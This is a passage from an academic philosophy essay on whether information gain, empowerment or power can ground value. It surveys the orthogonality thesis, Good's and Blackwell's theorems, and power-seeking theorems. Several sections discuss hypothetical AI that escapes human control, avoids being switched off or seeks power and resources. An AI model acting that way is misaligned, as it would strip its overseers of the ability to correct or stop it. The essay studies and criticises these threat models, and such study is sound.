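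Naturalists, who hold that goodness is a natural property like those the sciences study, have a decent reply. William Frankena argued in 1939 that Moore's kind of objection assumes what it is meant to prove, since someone who accepts a definition of "good" will not agree that the question is open. Correct definitions are also not always obvious. A person can use the word "circle" correctly for years and still wonder whether all the points on a circle are the same distance from its centre. If Moore's test were sound, no definition could teach anyone anything.

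This reply shows that the open question argument isn't a proof, but it gives no reason to believe the definition. The way people use the word "good" suggests that the definition is wrong. In the errand example, most people would choose the test that finds the right drug, even though reading the sheet has ten times the information gain. One could stipulate that "good" now means "raises M", but then the conclusion of the argument about the key would only be that fetching the key raises M, which everyone already knew.

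A better defence treats the bridge premise as a discovery. People talked about water for thousands of years before chemists discovered that it is H₂O. Whether it was a compound was still an open question in 1700, although it had been one all along. Richard Boyd's *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988) treats "good" in a similar way, as a word for whatever property has in fact been guiding people's use of it. That property might conceivably be empowerment. People call health, money, tools and freedom good, and all of these give their owners more options. This defence also suits Ringstrom and Schrater better than the one about meaning, because they offer a theory of value and don't claim to define the word "good".

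Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected in the early 1990s with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. It adapts Hilary Putnam's earlier thought experiment about a planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. When people there say "water", they are talking about XYZ. A visitor from Earth who says "that isn't water" doesn't contradict them, because the visitor and the locals use the word for different substances.

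On Moral Twin Earth, people use the word "good" much as people on Earth do, to praise things and to decide what to do, but a different property guides their use of it. In Horgan and Timmons's version, one planet's property concerns the consequences of actions and the other's concerns duties. Suppose instead that empowerment guides the word on Earth and relief from suffering guides it on Moral Twin Earth. An Earthling says that it would be good to fetch the key, and a Twin Earthling says that it would be better to leave the key and comfort somebody. They seem to disagree. Horgan and Timmons conclude that "good" doesn't work like "water", because if it did, the two speakers would be talking about different things and each could accept what the other had said.

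Naturalists have answered in several ways. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell (2013) argue that people can disagree, for instance about which concepts to use, even when they mean different things by their words. On this view the two speakers have a real dispute about how to decide what to do, but it isn't evidence that their words share a meaning. Janice Dowell (2016) doubts that anyone's intuitions about a language spoken on an imaginary planet are good evidence of what its words mean. Other naturalists suggest that both communities are talking about the same property and that at least one of them is often wrong about it.

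These replies may well be enough to defend naturalism as a general view, but they don't favour empowerment over relief from suffering or any other candidate. Chemists identified water with H₂O because doing so explained a great deal, such as why water splits into two volumes of hydrogen for every one of oxygen. Identifying goodness with M would similarly have to explain which things people judge good on reflection, and perhaps correct some of those judgements. Nobody has shown that it does. It is also unclear which quantity M should be. Fetching the key brings an information gain of 0 bits and an empowerment gain of 2 bits, so goodness can't be identical with both. Even the empowerment gain depends on how far ahead one looks, because counting single moves gives a different result from counting whole options. The composition of water doesn't depend on a choice like this.

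### Pleasure and preferences need a bridge too

Measures of pleasure and welfare have the same problem as measures of information. "A hot bath gives pleasure; whatever gives pleasure is good; so a hot bath is good" has the same form as the argument about the key. A neuroscientist could confirm that the bath gives pleasure without taking any view about value. The same is true if we replace "gives pleasure" with "raises welfare", at least if "welfare" stands for something measurable such as health or reported happiness. Moore aimed the open question argument at the view that "good" means "pleasant", among others, and one could set up a Moral Twin Earth against pleasure as easily as against empowerment.

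The same gap applies to preferences, as Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* about AI systems that learn values from human choices. Someone who picks one answer over another may be acting on a deep commitment or a passing whim, copying other people, misreading the options or trying to influence how the system behaves in future. The recorded choice looks the same in every case. He argues that it doesn't help to assume people have a utility function and estimate it from the data, because the assumption is itself a normative commitment. Spizzirri states Hume's Law without Prior's exceptions, but his point about preferences doesn't depend on them. Even a perfect record of what people want wouldn't show whether it would be good for them to get it.

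The gap therefore means that the bridge premise for empowerment needs support of its own, not that the premise is false. A critic who rejected it merely because nobody has derived it from facts would have to reject the premises about pleasure and welfare too. But those premises have more initial support. Nearly everyone who has had toothache already accepts that it is bad for the person who has it, and a theory of value can reasonably start from there. Far fewer people start out believing that a wider choice of distinguishable outcomes is good regardless of what the outcomes are.

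The most familiar argument for the bridge premise is that control and knowledge help with almost any purpose an agent might have, so it makes sense to acquire them before the purpose is known. But if this is the reason, their value comes from the purposes they serve, and the bridge premise should mention those purposes.

A bolder defender can say that knowledge or control is worth having for its own sake. This may not follow from any deeper principle, just as the badness of pain may not. The evidence would have to come from considering particular cases where someone gains knowledge or control that will never be useful for anything else, and judging whether the gain still seems worth something on reflection.

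The most ambitious argument for valuing these things is that every agent must value them. Some philosophers try to derive norms from what a living thing must do to maintain itself, and Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts at all is committed to valuing the freedom to act. Such arguments have to show more than that the valuing is necessary. In the logic that Russell uses, whatever is necessary is also obligatory, but only in the empty sense in which triangles ought to have three sides. Hume set a stricter standard for anyone who claims that a moral law binds every rational mind. "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it," he wrote, and he asked for proof that the two would be connected in every well-disposed mind, however different those minds were in other ways. He did not think anyone could prove this without appealing to experience.

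## Whether intelligence would lead an agent to these goals

A defender of curiosity or control can try a smaller claim than one about every rational mind: that any *sufficiently intelligent* agent would come to value learning or control for its own sake. For learning, the argument would run as follows:

1. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would value learning for its own sake.
2. Whatever every sufficiently intelligent agent would value for its own sake is good.
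3. So learning is good.

The argument for control has the same form. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis conflicts with its first premise but has no bearing on the second, which is another bridge premise.

### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. A brilliant agent could care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or only about calculating more decimal places of pi. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. This skill can serve any end, so having more of it doesn't favour one end over another.

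Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also takes a desire. If he was right, an agent could learn every fact without acquiring a new final goal. This supports Bostrom's view that intelligence doesn't determine an agent's final goals, but his view doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or might be highly intelligent without forming them. Bostrom also allows that there may be objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, but an agent could plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to understand them.

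Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his own pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom leaves that open and observes that the man could still be excellent at getting what he wants.

Bostrom expects intelligent agents to seek many kinds of information, because information helps them reach their goals. But they may want it only as a means, and stop seeking it when it no longer helps. He illustrates this with the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. An AI with reliable expert advisers might likewise have little use for knowledge of its own, and if learning takes up time or memory, it might prefer to know less. The agent that calculates pi would leave the record of ten coin tosses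 unread, because those 10 bits wouldn't help it find another digit. Armstrong argues similarly in *General Purpose Intelligence* that an AI accumulating power would stop if it found a better way to reach its goals.

### How much the thesis claims

Armstrong points out that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wanted to be much less intelligent wouldn't stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal took five planets' worth of material to write down couldn't function at all. He sets such goals aside and argues that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any other goal.

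One of his arguments uses an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. Suppose we connect an oracle to a system of ordinary human ability whose goal is to calculate pi. The system asks the oracle what each available action would lead to, and picks the one that yields the most digits. Together, the two pursue this goal with superhuman skill. So anyone who thinks that no superintelligence could have this goal must explain why nobody could build the oracle, or why it would stop working once connected. The argument is convincing about what is possible, but it doesn't establish how often such agents would arise in practice.

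*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes two versions of the orthogonality thesis. In the weak version, for more or less any level of intelligence and any final goal, there is *some* environment in which an agent could have both. In the strong version, an agent could have both in *any* environment. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* (Cooper, 2022) complains that people defend the weaker claim that a clever AI need not be benign, then rely on the much stronger claim that intelligence and motivation have almost nothing to do with each other.

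The weak version is enough to refute the claim that *any* sufficiently intelligent agent would value learning for its own sake, since that claim fails if even one exception is possible. Someone could still claim that most highly intelligent agents would value it, or most of those that people are likely to build. The weak version is compatible with both of these claims, so judging them requires other evidence.

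### Could an agent think its way to a better goal?

A natural objection is that an agent clever enough to outwit everybody would also be clever enough to wonder whether calculating pi is worthwhile. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, develop this objection against the usual argument that AI threatens human survival, which combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that a superintelligent AI would escape human control. They argue that these two premises use different notions of intelligence. Escaping human control would require general intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds, including thinking about ethics. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to pursue whatever goal one already has.

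Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent AI that wants to win at the board game Go. It might think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, and it might realise that it can't win if somebody switches it off. They ask why it wouldn't also realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, other things being equal. It seems arbitrary to them that the AI could think about how to reach its goal but not about what is better. If they are right, an AI might compare winning at Go with understanding the universe, and change its goal.

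Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goal. But it needs a standard to judge whether another goal would be better. An AI whose final goal is to produce paperclips will compare goals by how many paperclips they would lead to, and its current goal will nearly always be the best by that standard. He allows for unusual cases, such as a more powerful AI offering to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the first AI changes its goal. The first AI would accept in order to get the paperclips made.

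Häggström says that the Go player can consider the thought that keeping a promise is better, other things being equal, without accepting it. Intelligence helps an agent avoid false beliefs as well as reach true ones, so a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. The thought about promises is also false if "better" means "wins more games of Go".

But "better" needn't mean that, even to the Go player. People can ask whether their own deepest goals are good ones, and an AI with all the abilities people have could presumably understand the question. Häggström sees the difficulty and replies that understanding isn't enough. The AI could work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments and still not care. To guarantee that it changed its goal, three things would have to be true:

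- there are objective moral truths;
- any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them;
- any such agent that knows them will act on them.

He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it but concedes that, if true, it would defeat most of his argument. He also concedes that the argument is slightly circular, because it assumes that final goals can be stable.

So Müller and Cannon have good grounds for saying that a generally intelligent agent could reflect on its goals, but they need the Tall Order to predict what it would conclude. Even then, if all three conditions held and only pleasure were good for its own sake, intelligent agents would converge on pleasure. To predict that they would converge on learning, a defender of learning must also assume that learning is good for its own sake, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

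### Land and Taylor

The philosopher Nick Land rejects the orthogonality thesis without appealing to moral truth. In blog posts in the 2010s, he argued that the aims Bostrom treats as means, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, are the only real purposes. In his view, every final goal nature has produced began as a means that grew out of proportion, and the ultimate aim of intelligence is more intelligence.

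Even if Land is right about nature, his conclusion doesn't follow. A taste for sugar helped people's ancestors find energy, and many people now enjoy sweet drinks that contain almost none. So a means can turn into an end that no longer serves its original purpose, and nothing in this process makes intelligence the only possible result. Wanting more intelligence also isn't quite the same as valuing learning or control. A faster processor might make an agent more intelligent without reducing its uncertainty about anything outside itself.

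*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay defending Land's position, makes a better objection. It accepts that the imaginary paperclip maximiser shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee human values, but disputes the further assumption that such a crude goal would survive open-ended reflection. Häggström's answer, that an agent judges any change by the goal it already has, works for an agent with a definite goal that it can state clearly. But people often don't know what their final goals are, or whether they have any, and they do change their minds about what to live for. An AI might be similar, depending on how its designers made it.

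In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor defends a position between Bostrom's and Land's. She argues that an agent's values depend partly on its concepts and on the shortcuts it uses in thinking, both of which change as it learns. She therefore denies that an agent divides neatly into beliefs, which improve as it becomes more intelligent, and values, which stay the same.

For example, imagine an agent built in the eighteenth century to preserve caloric, the invisible fluid that many chemists of the time identified with heat. Learning that there is no such fluid would force the agent to reconsider its goal, but wouldn't determine what the new goal should be. It might try to keep things warm, prevent energy from being wasted, or give up the project.

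This seems right about many agents, and it is a real objection to the idea that intelligence has no effect on values. But it gives little support to the expectation that all intelligent agents will end up valuing learning. Häggström, developing a suggestion of Armstrong's, pictures an agent's changing goals as a path through the space of possible goals. The orthogonality thesis implies that a path can end almost anywhere, and the Tall Order implies that every path ends at the same point. There could also be an intermediate number of end points, and Taylor's view fits this possibility most easily. A commenter on *The Obliqueness Thesis* concluded that an AI's values matter as much as ever unless all mature superintelligences end up with the same ones.

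### Heylighen's argument from relevance

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that an agent whose intelligence was separate from its values could hardly think at all. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are

30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

possible sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take any of 10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer could examine them all, and faster computers would barely help, since looking one turn further ahead in chess multiplies the work by 30. An intelligent agent therefore has to ignore nearly all its options without examining them. Heylighen connects this with what AI researchers call the frame problem, the difficulty of picking out what is relevant when almost anything might be.

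He argues that animals' values pick out what is relevant. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before it has swallowed enough to be poisoned. Large language models acquired a similar filter from human writing, along with many human values. He thinks a model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production will never suggest using human flesh as raw material, because nothing in the writing it learned from makes that a plausible next step.

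Heylighen is right that no agent can search exhaustively, and that it needs some way to judge which steps are promising. But these judgements can come from the agent's goal. DeepMind's program AlphaZero, presented in 2017, had no goal in chess except winning. It learned to recognise promising positions by playing against itself, guided only by the results. It played better than any human while considering only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of moves. Heylighen could answer that chess is a closed world with fixed rules. He argues that no computer could achieve a goal such as eliminating every possible obstacle, because the real world has endless obstacles. That is true, but an agent with a strange goal only needs to remove enough obstacles to make progress.

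His argument about language models is also weaker than it looks. He acknowledges that they need guardrails, meaning training to refuse certain requests, because people may ask for help with bombs or blackmail. That training would be unnecessary if a model's knowledge could serve only good ends.

Even if Heylighen were right, his argument would be awkward for defenders of the grounding claim to adopt. He thinks animals and people behave intelligently because they have many values, which often conflict and keep one another in check. On his view, an agent that cared about a single quantity would be less flexible and so less intelligent, whether that quantity was empowerment gain or the number of paperclips.

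### The argument from selection

Another argument for convergence relies on competition rather than on what agents would think. If agents compete for resources, those whose goals don't help them compete will die out, however stable those goals are. Land argues that an intelligence devoted to improving itself will beat one that spends its effort on anything else. Schmidhuber expects that people will give self-improving AIs all sorts of goals, and that physics and the supply of resources will determine which goals help the AIs multiply. He remarks that the survivors will define in hindsight what is "moral".

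The strength of this pressure depends on the environment. Miller and colleagues think that an AI far more powerful than everything around it could keep any goal it liked, while an AI with a few powerful neighbours might change its goal somewhat to win their trust. AIs would converge on nearly the same goal only if many of them, with similar power, were competing on the edge of survival. This convergence would contradict the strong version of the orthogonality thesis but not the weak one. The shared goal would be suited to influencing other agents, for example by making credible promises and threats, and would give no special place to learning.

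Selection can also work against learning. Suppose that curiosity lets one group of AIs copy themselves 1% faster per generation than an otherwise identical group. After 1,000 generations, the curious AIs will have gained on the others by a factor of

1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000.

If curiosity uses more resources than it brings in, and the incurious group has the 1% advantage, the incurious AIs will gain by the same factor. Which group wins depends on whether learning yields a net gain in that environment.

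Even where learning is advantageous, selection may not produce agents that value it for its own sake. An agent that wants knowledge only as a means will seek it in the same situations, provided it can tell when knowledge will be useful. A simple animal can't tell, so it is better off with a built-in appetite for novelty. A highly intelligent agent needs that appetite less because it can work out when learning will help. The argument from selection is therefore weakest for highly intelligent agents, which are the ones the defender of learning has in mind.

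Schmidhuber's remark is a plausible prediction of what the survivors will approve of, but they could be wrong. If they had won by torturing their rivals, they might well approve of torture, but that wouldn't make torture any better. Heylighen accepts that selection could make AIs dangerous. He warns that AIs selected for their ability to copy themselves might compete with people for electricity, and he doesn't suggest that their success would make this good.

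### Possible motives and correct values

The orthogonality thesis is about what intelligent agents could want, which is a separate question from what is worth wanting. An AI that calculates pi may be indifferent to pain, but that doesn't show that pain isn't bad. Similarly, its indifference to knowledge doesn't show that knowledge has no final value. Someone who thinks that knowledge is good in itself can accept Bostrom's thesis and add that some possible superintelligences would fail to appreciate this value, but they can't claim that intelligence guarantees appreciating it.

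Convergence would leave the second question open too. If every highly intelligent agent did come to value learning for its own sake, that would be a descriptive fact about those agents, and on the other side of the is-ought gap from the claim that they were right. But a fact can be evidence for something it doesn't entail. Let V be the claim that learning has final value, and C the discovery that highly intelligent agents converge on valuing it for its own sake. By Bayes's rule,

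odds on V after learning C = odds on V before × P(C | V) / P(C | not V).

Suppose selection would have made agents value learning whether or not it has final value, so that C has a probability of 0.9 either way. The ratio is then 1, and C is no evidence that learning has final value. Sharon Street raised a similar problem about human values in 2006. She argued that natural selection would have led people to care about their children's survival whether or not it was objectively good, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if selection had also led them to the truth about what is good.

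If C has a probability of 0.3 when V is true and 0.1 when V is false, the ratio is 3. Someone who began with even odds on V should be 75% confident of it after learning that C is true. A moral realist, who believes there are objective truths about value, could reasonably expect a ratio above 1 if intelligent agents can discover those truths and be moved by them. Someone who thinks there are no such truths has no similar reason to expect it.

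The realist would also have to rule out other explanations of the agreement. Language models that praise knowledge may have picked this up from human writing, and designers who reward an agent for learning progress push it towards curiosity. Better evidence would come from agents that began with very different goals, learned from different data and didn't copy one another, yet came to value learning after examining arguments for and against it. They would also have to keep valuing it when it could no longer be useful to them. Convincing cases would be even harder to find for control, because agents that seek control tend to survive competition whether or not control is good.

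## The argument that learning and control are valuable only as means

Learning and control are useful for almost anything, so it is hard to tell whether they would be worth having if they weren't useful. Decision theorists and economists have worked out how useful they are and under what conditions. Their results suggest a simple account, instrumentalism, on which learning and control are good only because they help agents get other good things. If it is right, the grounding claim is wrong, because a high-scoring goal would be good only when the learning or control served something else.

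### What free information is worth

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should base a decision on more evidence rather than less. His example was a bet on a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning relative to the fact that the champion jockey will ride him, and another relative to everything the bettor knows. Both figures are correct on the theory of probability that Ayer was criticising, so it isn't obvious why the bettor should prefer the second.

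In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a free observation made before a decision never lowers the agent's expected utility, and raises it if the observation might change which act is best. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the idea to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a note that Frank Ramsey left unpublished.

The drug test from the errand example shows how the proof works. Suppose a cure is worth 1 and any other outcome 0. Each entry below is the probability of a test result multiplied by the chance that the drug then cures the patient.

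| | Test points to drug A | Test points to drug B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give drug A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Give drug B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A doctor who doesn't run the test has to pick one row, and expects 0.5. A doctor who runs it can pick the best entry in each column, and expects 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The value of the information is the difference, 0.5.

Good's proof generalises this. If f(j, k) is the entry for act j and observation k, then

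Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

The left side adds up the best entry in each column, and the right side is the best row total. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent who has made the observation can always ignore it and stick to one row. The two sides are equal when a single act is best, or tied for best, whatever the agent observes.

This is the case with the ten coin tosses. The table for the sheet has 1,024 columns, and in each column both drugs have the same entry, 1/1,024 × 0.5. The best entries add up to 0.5, which is what the doctor expected without the sheet. So the sheet is worth 0 and the test is worth 0.5, though the sheet has ten times as many bits.

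The sheet has nothing to do with the patient, but even relevant information can be worthless. Suppose the doctor is already 90% sure that drug A is the right one, and the only test available is correct 80% of the time. If the test points to drug B, the doctor's confidence in drug A falls to about 69%, so the doctor still prescribes drug A. The test yields about 0.1 bits of information about which drug is right, but it can't change what happens to the patient.

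Good's theorem is about expected utility, so true information can still do harm. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives an example. Someone thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 whatever the weather, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out has an expected value of 7, so they plan to stay in. If they learn that it isn't raining, the expected value of going out rises to 10, so they go. If it is windy, they get 6 instead of 8. But if a glance out of the window would tell them only whether it is raining, the expected value of looking before they decide is 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 8, or about 9.3, which is better than the 8 they would get by staying in without looking.

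The theorem also assumes that the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule and chooses the act with the highest expected utility, and that looking does not change what the acts would lead to. The possible observations must also divide up the possibilities without overlapping. Pettigrew shows how overlap can cause trouble, using an agent that is equally likely to be in any of four positions, which we can picture as numbered round a circle. If it looks, it learns only that it is in its true position or one of the two beside it. In position 1, it learns that it is in 4, 1 or 2. Two of those are even, so a bet on "even" that wins 4 or loses 6 now seems worth taking, and the agent loses 6. In every other position, looking likewise leads it to make a losing bet. It would do better not to look, even though everything it learns is true.

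*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" and attributes the error to the proof's assumptions. For most ordinary decisions, though, those assumptions are reasonable and the theorem is a good answer to Ayer. According to the theorem, evidence is valuable to a bettor because it can improve the bet.

### Sources that no one can rank without a decision

Hosiasson's more general result, as Pettigrew explains it, is that a source of information that settles everything another source settles is at least as useful for every decision. In the early 1950s the mathematician David Blackwell found the exact condition, which also covers noisy sources. One source is at least as useful as another for every decision if and only if someone could produce the second source's readings by adding noise to the first's alone.

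For example, anyone with a perfect drug test can imitate one that is 80% accurate by randomly reversing a fifth of the results. They could then make the same choices as someone using the worse test, so the perfect test is at least as useful. Blackwell's theorem also proves the more surprising converse, that if one source of information is *not* a degraded copy of another, it is more useful than the other for some decision.

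The drug test and the sheet aren't degraded copies of each other, since neither gives any information about what the other reveals. So there must be decisions that favour each, and no ranking of the two holds for every decision. The choice of drug favours the test. For someone who wins 1 by guessing the first toss correctly, the sheet is worth 0.5 and the test is worth nothing.

Most pairs of sources are like this, even when both are about the same question. Suppose half of a doctor's patients have an illness. A sensitive test is positive for every ill patient, but also for half the healthy ones. A cautious test is never positive for a healthy patient, but misses half the ill ones. Each has an information gain of about 0.31 bits. What they are worth depends on the costs of the doctor's mistakes:

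| Cost of leaving an ill patient untreated | Cost of treating a healthy patient | Worth of sensitive test | Worth of cautious test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the first row, a doctor with no test treats everybody, at an expected cost of 0.5 per patient. The sensitive test identifies half the healthy patients, which lowers the expected cost by 0.25. A patient who tests negative on the cautious test still has a one-in-three chance of being ill, so the doctor still treats everybody and the test saves nothing. In the second row, only the cautious test lowers the expected cost.

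Information gain never conflicts with Blackwell's ranking, because degrading a source can't add information to it. But information gain also ranks the great majority of pairs, which Blackwell's theorem leaves unranked. Its ranking of those pairs must be based on something other than usefulness for every decision.

### Bits as the payoff of one task

What does the ranking is a particular task. Suppose a forecaster has to give probabilities for everything that might be true, and afterwards receives

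score = log₂ q,

where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what turned out to be true. Certainty in the truth scores 0, a probability of 1/2 scores −1, and a probability of 1/1,024 scores −10. Forecasters who want the best expected score should report the probabilities they actually believe. Their expected score is then −H(Θ) before an observation, and −H(Θ | Y) on average after it. The value of the observation to the forecaster is therefore

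−H(Θ | Y) − (−H(Θ)) = H(Θ) − H(Θ | Y),

which is the formula for information gain. Reading the sheet takes this forecaster from −10 to 0, and running the drug test takes them from −1 to 0.

This is the decision-theoretic justification that José Bernardo gave in 1979. It shows that information gain is the value of information for someone whose job is to report probabilities under a logarithmic score. A different score gives different values. Suppose the forecaster instead receives 2q minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast, which also rewards honesty. The sheet is then worth about 0.999 and the test 0.5, so the sheet is worth about twice as much as the test rather than ten times as much.

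A defender can say that the logarithmic score is special because scores on independent questions add up. That is a good property if each toss matters as much as the choice of drug, but it doesn't show that each toss matters that much.

Accurate beliefs may be worth having for their own sake. Pettigrew describes a version of Good's theorem, proved by Graham Oddie in 1997, in which the payoff is the accuracy of the agent's beliefs instead of the success of its actions. The agent still never expects to lose by gathering evidence, so somebody who values accuracy for its own sake has a reason to read the sheet. But Oddie's theorem can't show that accuracy has final value, because it takes the value of accuracy as given, just as Good's takes the agent's utilities as given.

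### Control as a means to goals not yet known

The economist David Kreps proved a similar result about options in 1979. He considered a person who chooses a menu now and an item from it later. For example, someone booking a restaurant for tomorrow may prefer one that serves fish and steak to one that serves only fish, even if they think they will probably want fish.

Kreps assumed that the person can rank all the menus consistently and that adding items never makes a menu worse. He also assumed that if some extra items make no difference to a menu, they still make no difference once the menu has grown in other ways. He proved that anyone who meets these conditions ranks menus as if by the rule

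value of a menu = Σₛ max U(x, s),

where s is a taste the person might turn out to have, U(x, s) is the worth of item x to someone with that taste, and the maximum is over the items on the menu. The likelihood of each taste is already included in U. This is a sum of best entries, as in Good's proof, with unknown tastes in place of unknown facts.

Suppose exactly one of the robot's 8 possible outcomes will turn out to be worth anything to it, and each is equally likely to be that one. Without the key, the robot can bring about 2 of the outcomes, so its chance of getting the valuable one is 1/4. With the key, it can bring about all 8, so its chance is 1. If the valuable outcome is worth 1, the key is worth 3/4. But if the valuable outcome is certain to be one of the 2 the robot can already bring about, the key adds no value. The key increases empowerment by 2 bits in both cases.

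Even in the first case, an action that lowers expected empowerment can make the robot more likely to get what it wants. When the key hung above the well, the expected change in empowerment was −0.1 bits, so the robot stayed put. But if nothing at the bottom of the well is worth having, trying for the key gives the robot a 0.3 chance of getting what it wants, while staying put gives it only 0.25. On a logarithmic scale, the loss from 2 outcomes to 1 is as large as the gain from 2 to 4, but nothing about this robot's goals supports weighting them equally.

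People often want freedom without having any particular use for it in mind. The political philosopher Ian Carter, writing in the 1990s, explained this without assuming that they want it for its own sake. He argued that freedom can have "non-specific" instrumental value, meaning that it is valuable as a means, but its value isn't just the value of the particular options that seem worthwhile today. Similarly, travellers take spare cash because they don't know what they will need it for, and would have little reason to take it if they were sure they would need nothing. Carter's argument makes sense of wanting more freedom in general, and is perhaps the best defence an instrumentalist can give of task-independent measures of control. But it depends on ignorance, because the more an agent knows about what it will want, the less reason it has to keep every option open.

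### Power averaged over many goals

Researchers on AI safety know a related idea as instrumental convergence, the claim that the same few means are useful for very many final goals. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom made it well known in 2008 and 2012, with examples such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues turned it into mathematics by defining an agent's power as how well it could do on average over many possible goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives their definition:

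power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)].

R is a possible goal, expressed as a reward for each state. V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent can collect under R starting from state s. The discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, and a reward n steps away counts for γⁿ of its full amount. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

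Suppose the robot must pick one outcome within reach and remain there for ever, and that each possible goal gives every outcome an independent random reward between 0 and 1. The formula then reduces to the average of the highest of k random numbers:

power = k/(k + 1).

The robot's power is 2/3 without the key and 8/9 with it, a gain of about 0.22. If something else then raised the number of outcomes from 8 to 32, the robot's power would rise by only about 0.08, because the best of 8 outcomes is usually fairly good already. Empowerment would rise by 2 bits in both cases.

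Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options have at least as much power for most goals. By "most" they meant most ways of reshuffling the rewards among the states. Suppose there are three final outcomes, one of which is being switched off. If a goal gives each outcome a different reward, there are six ways to arrange those rewards. In four of them, the agent must stay on to reach the best outcome. They concluded that most goals give an agent a reason to avoid being switched off.

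Thorstad criticises the use of these theorems to predict that AI systems will take power from people, and two of his criticisms also bear on value. In one, he replaces the single switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large, inescapable network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Accepting this would mean that building a Dreamland is an easy way to make AI systems safe. It is more plausible that a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them similarly. But then counting states was a poor guide to what the agent had reason to do even before Dreamland was added. Counting states could mislead in the case of the robot's key too, since the key might give access to six rooms that differ only in the colour of a lampshade.

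In the other, he points out that an agent acts on its own values, not on reshuffled ones. One of his agents values being switched off at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, so it will switch itself off. Staying on would be better under most reshufflings of its values, but that gives it no reason to stay on. Somebody who doesn't know an agent's goal can average over possible goals to work out what would probably be useful to it, but an agent that knows its own goal doesn't need the average.

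Thorstad also separates the claim that something would help an agent from the claim that the agent would pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) is more sympathetic. It notes that the earlier theorems make substantial assumptions about the situations agents face and about their goals, such as maximising a discounted sum of rewards. Tarsney instead describes a situation by the set of lotteries over outcomes available to the agent. If one set includes everything in another, an agent that maximises expected utility never does worse with the larger set, whatever its goal. Good's result fits this framework, because an agent that receives free information can ignore it and still choose any lottery it could have chosen before.

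In practice, agents seldom choose between a set of options and a larger set that includes it, because most actions close some options and open others. Tarsney proves that, without knowing something about what the agent wants, we can't extend the ranking to every pair of situations and still predict which one an agent is more likely to choose. In his proof, an agent facing eight possible outcomes chooses between two kinds of power. The first lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other seven equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/10, leaving each of the others at 1/10.

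An agent that is happy with any outcome but one is certain to get what it wants with the first kind of power, and has a 9/10 chance with the second. An agent that wants just one of the eight outcomes has a 1/7 chance with the first kind and a 3/10 chance with the second. The two agents therefore make opposite choices, and no single ranking of the two kinds of power suits both. This result about control is similar to Blackwell's theorem about information.

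Tarsney still finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. The claim is most informative about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because almost anyone would want to be able to bring about almost any outcome. It is not very informative in a world of many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things, such as a quiet life.

### Empowering people whose goals are unknown

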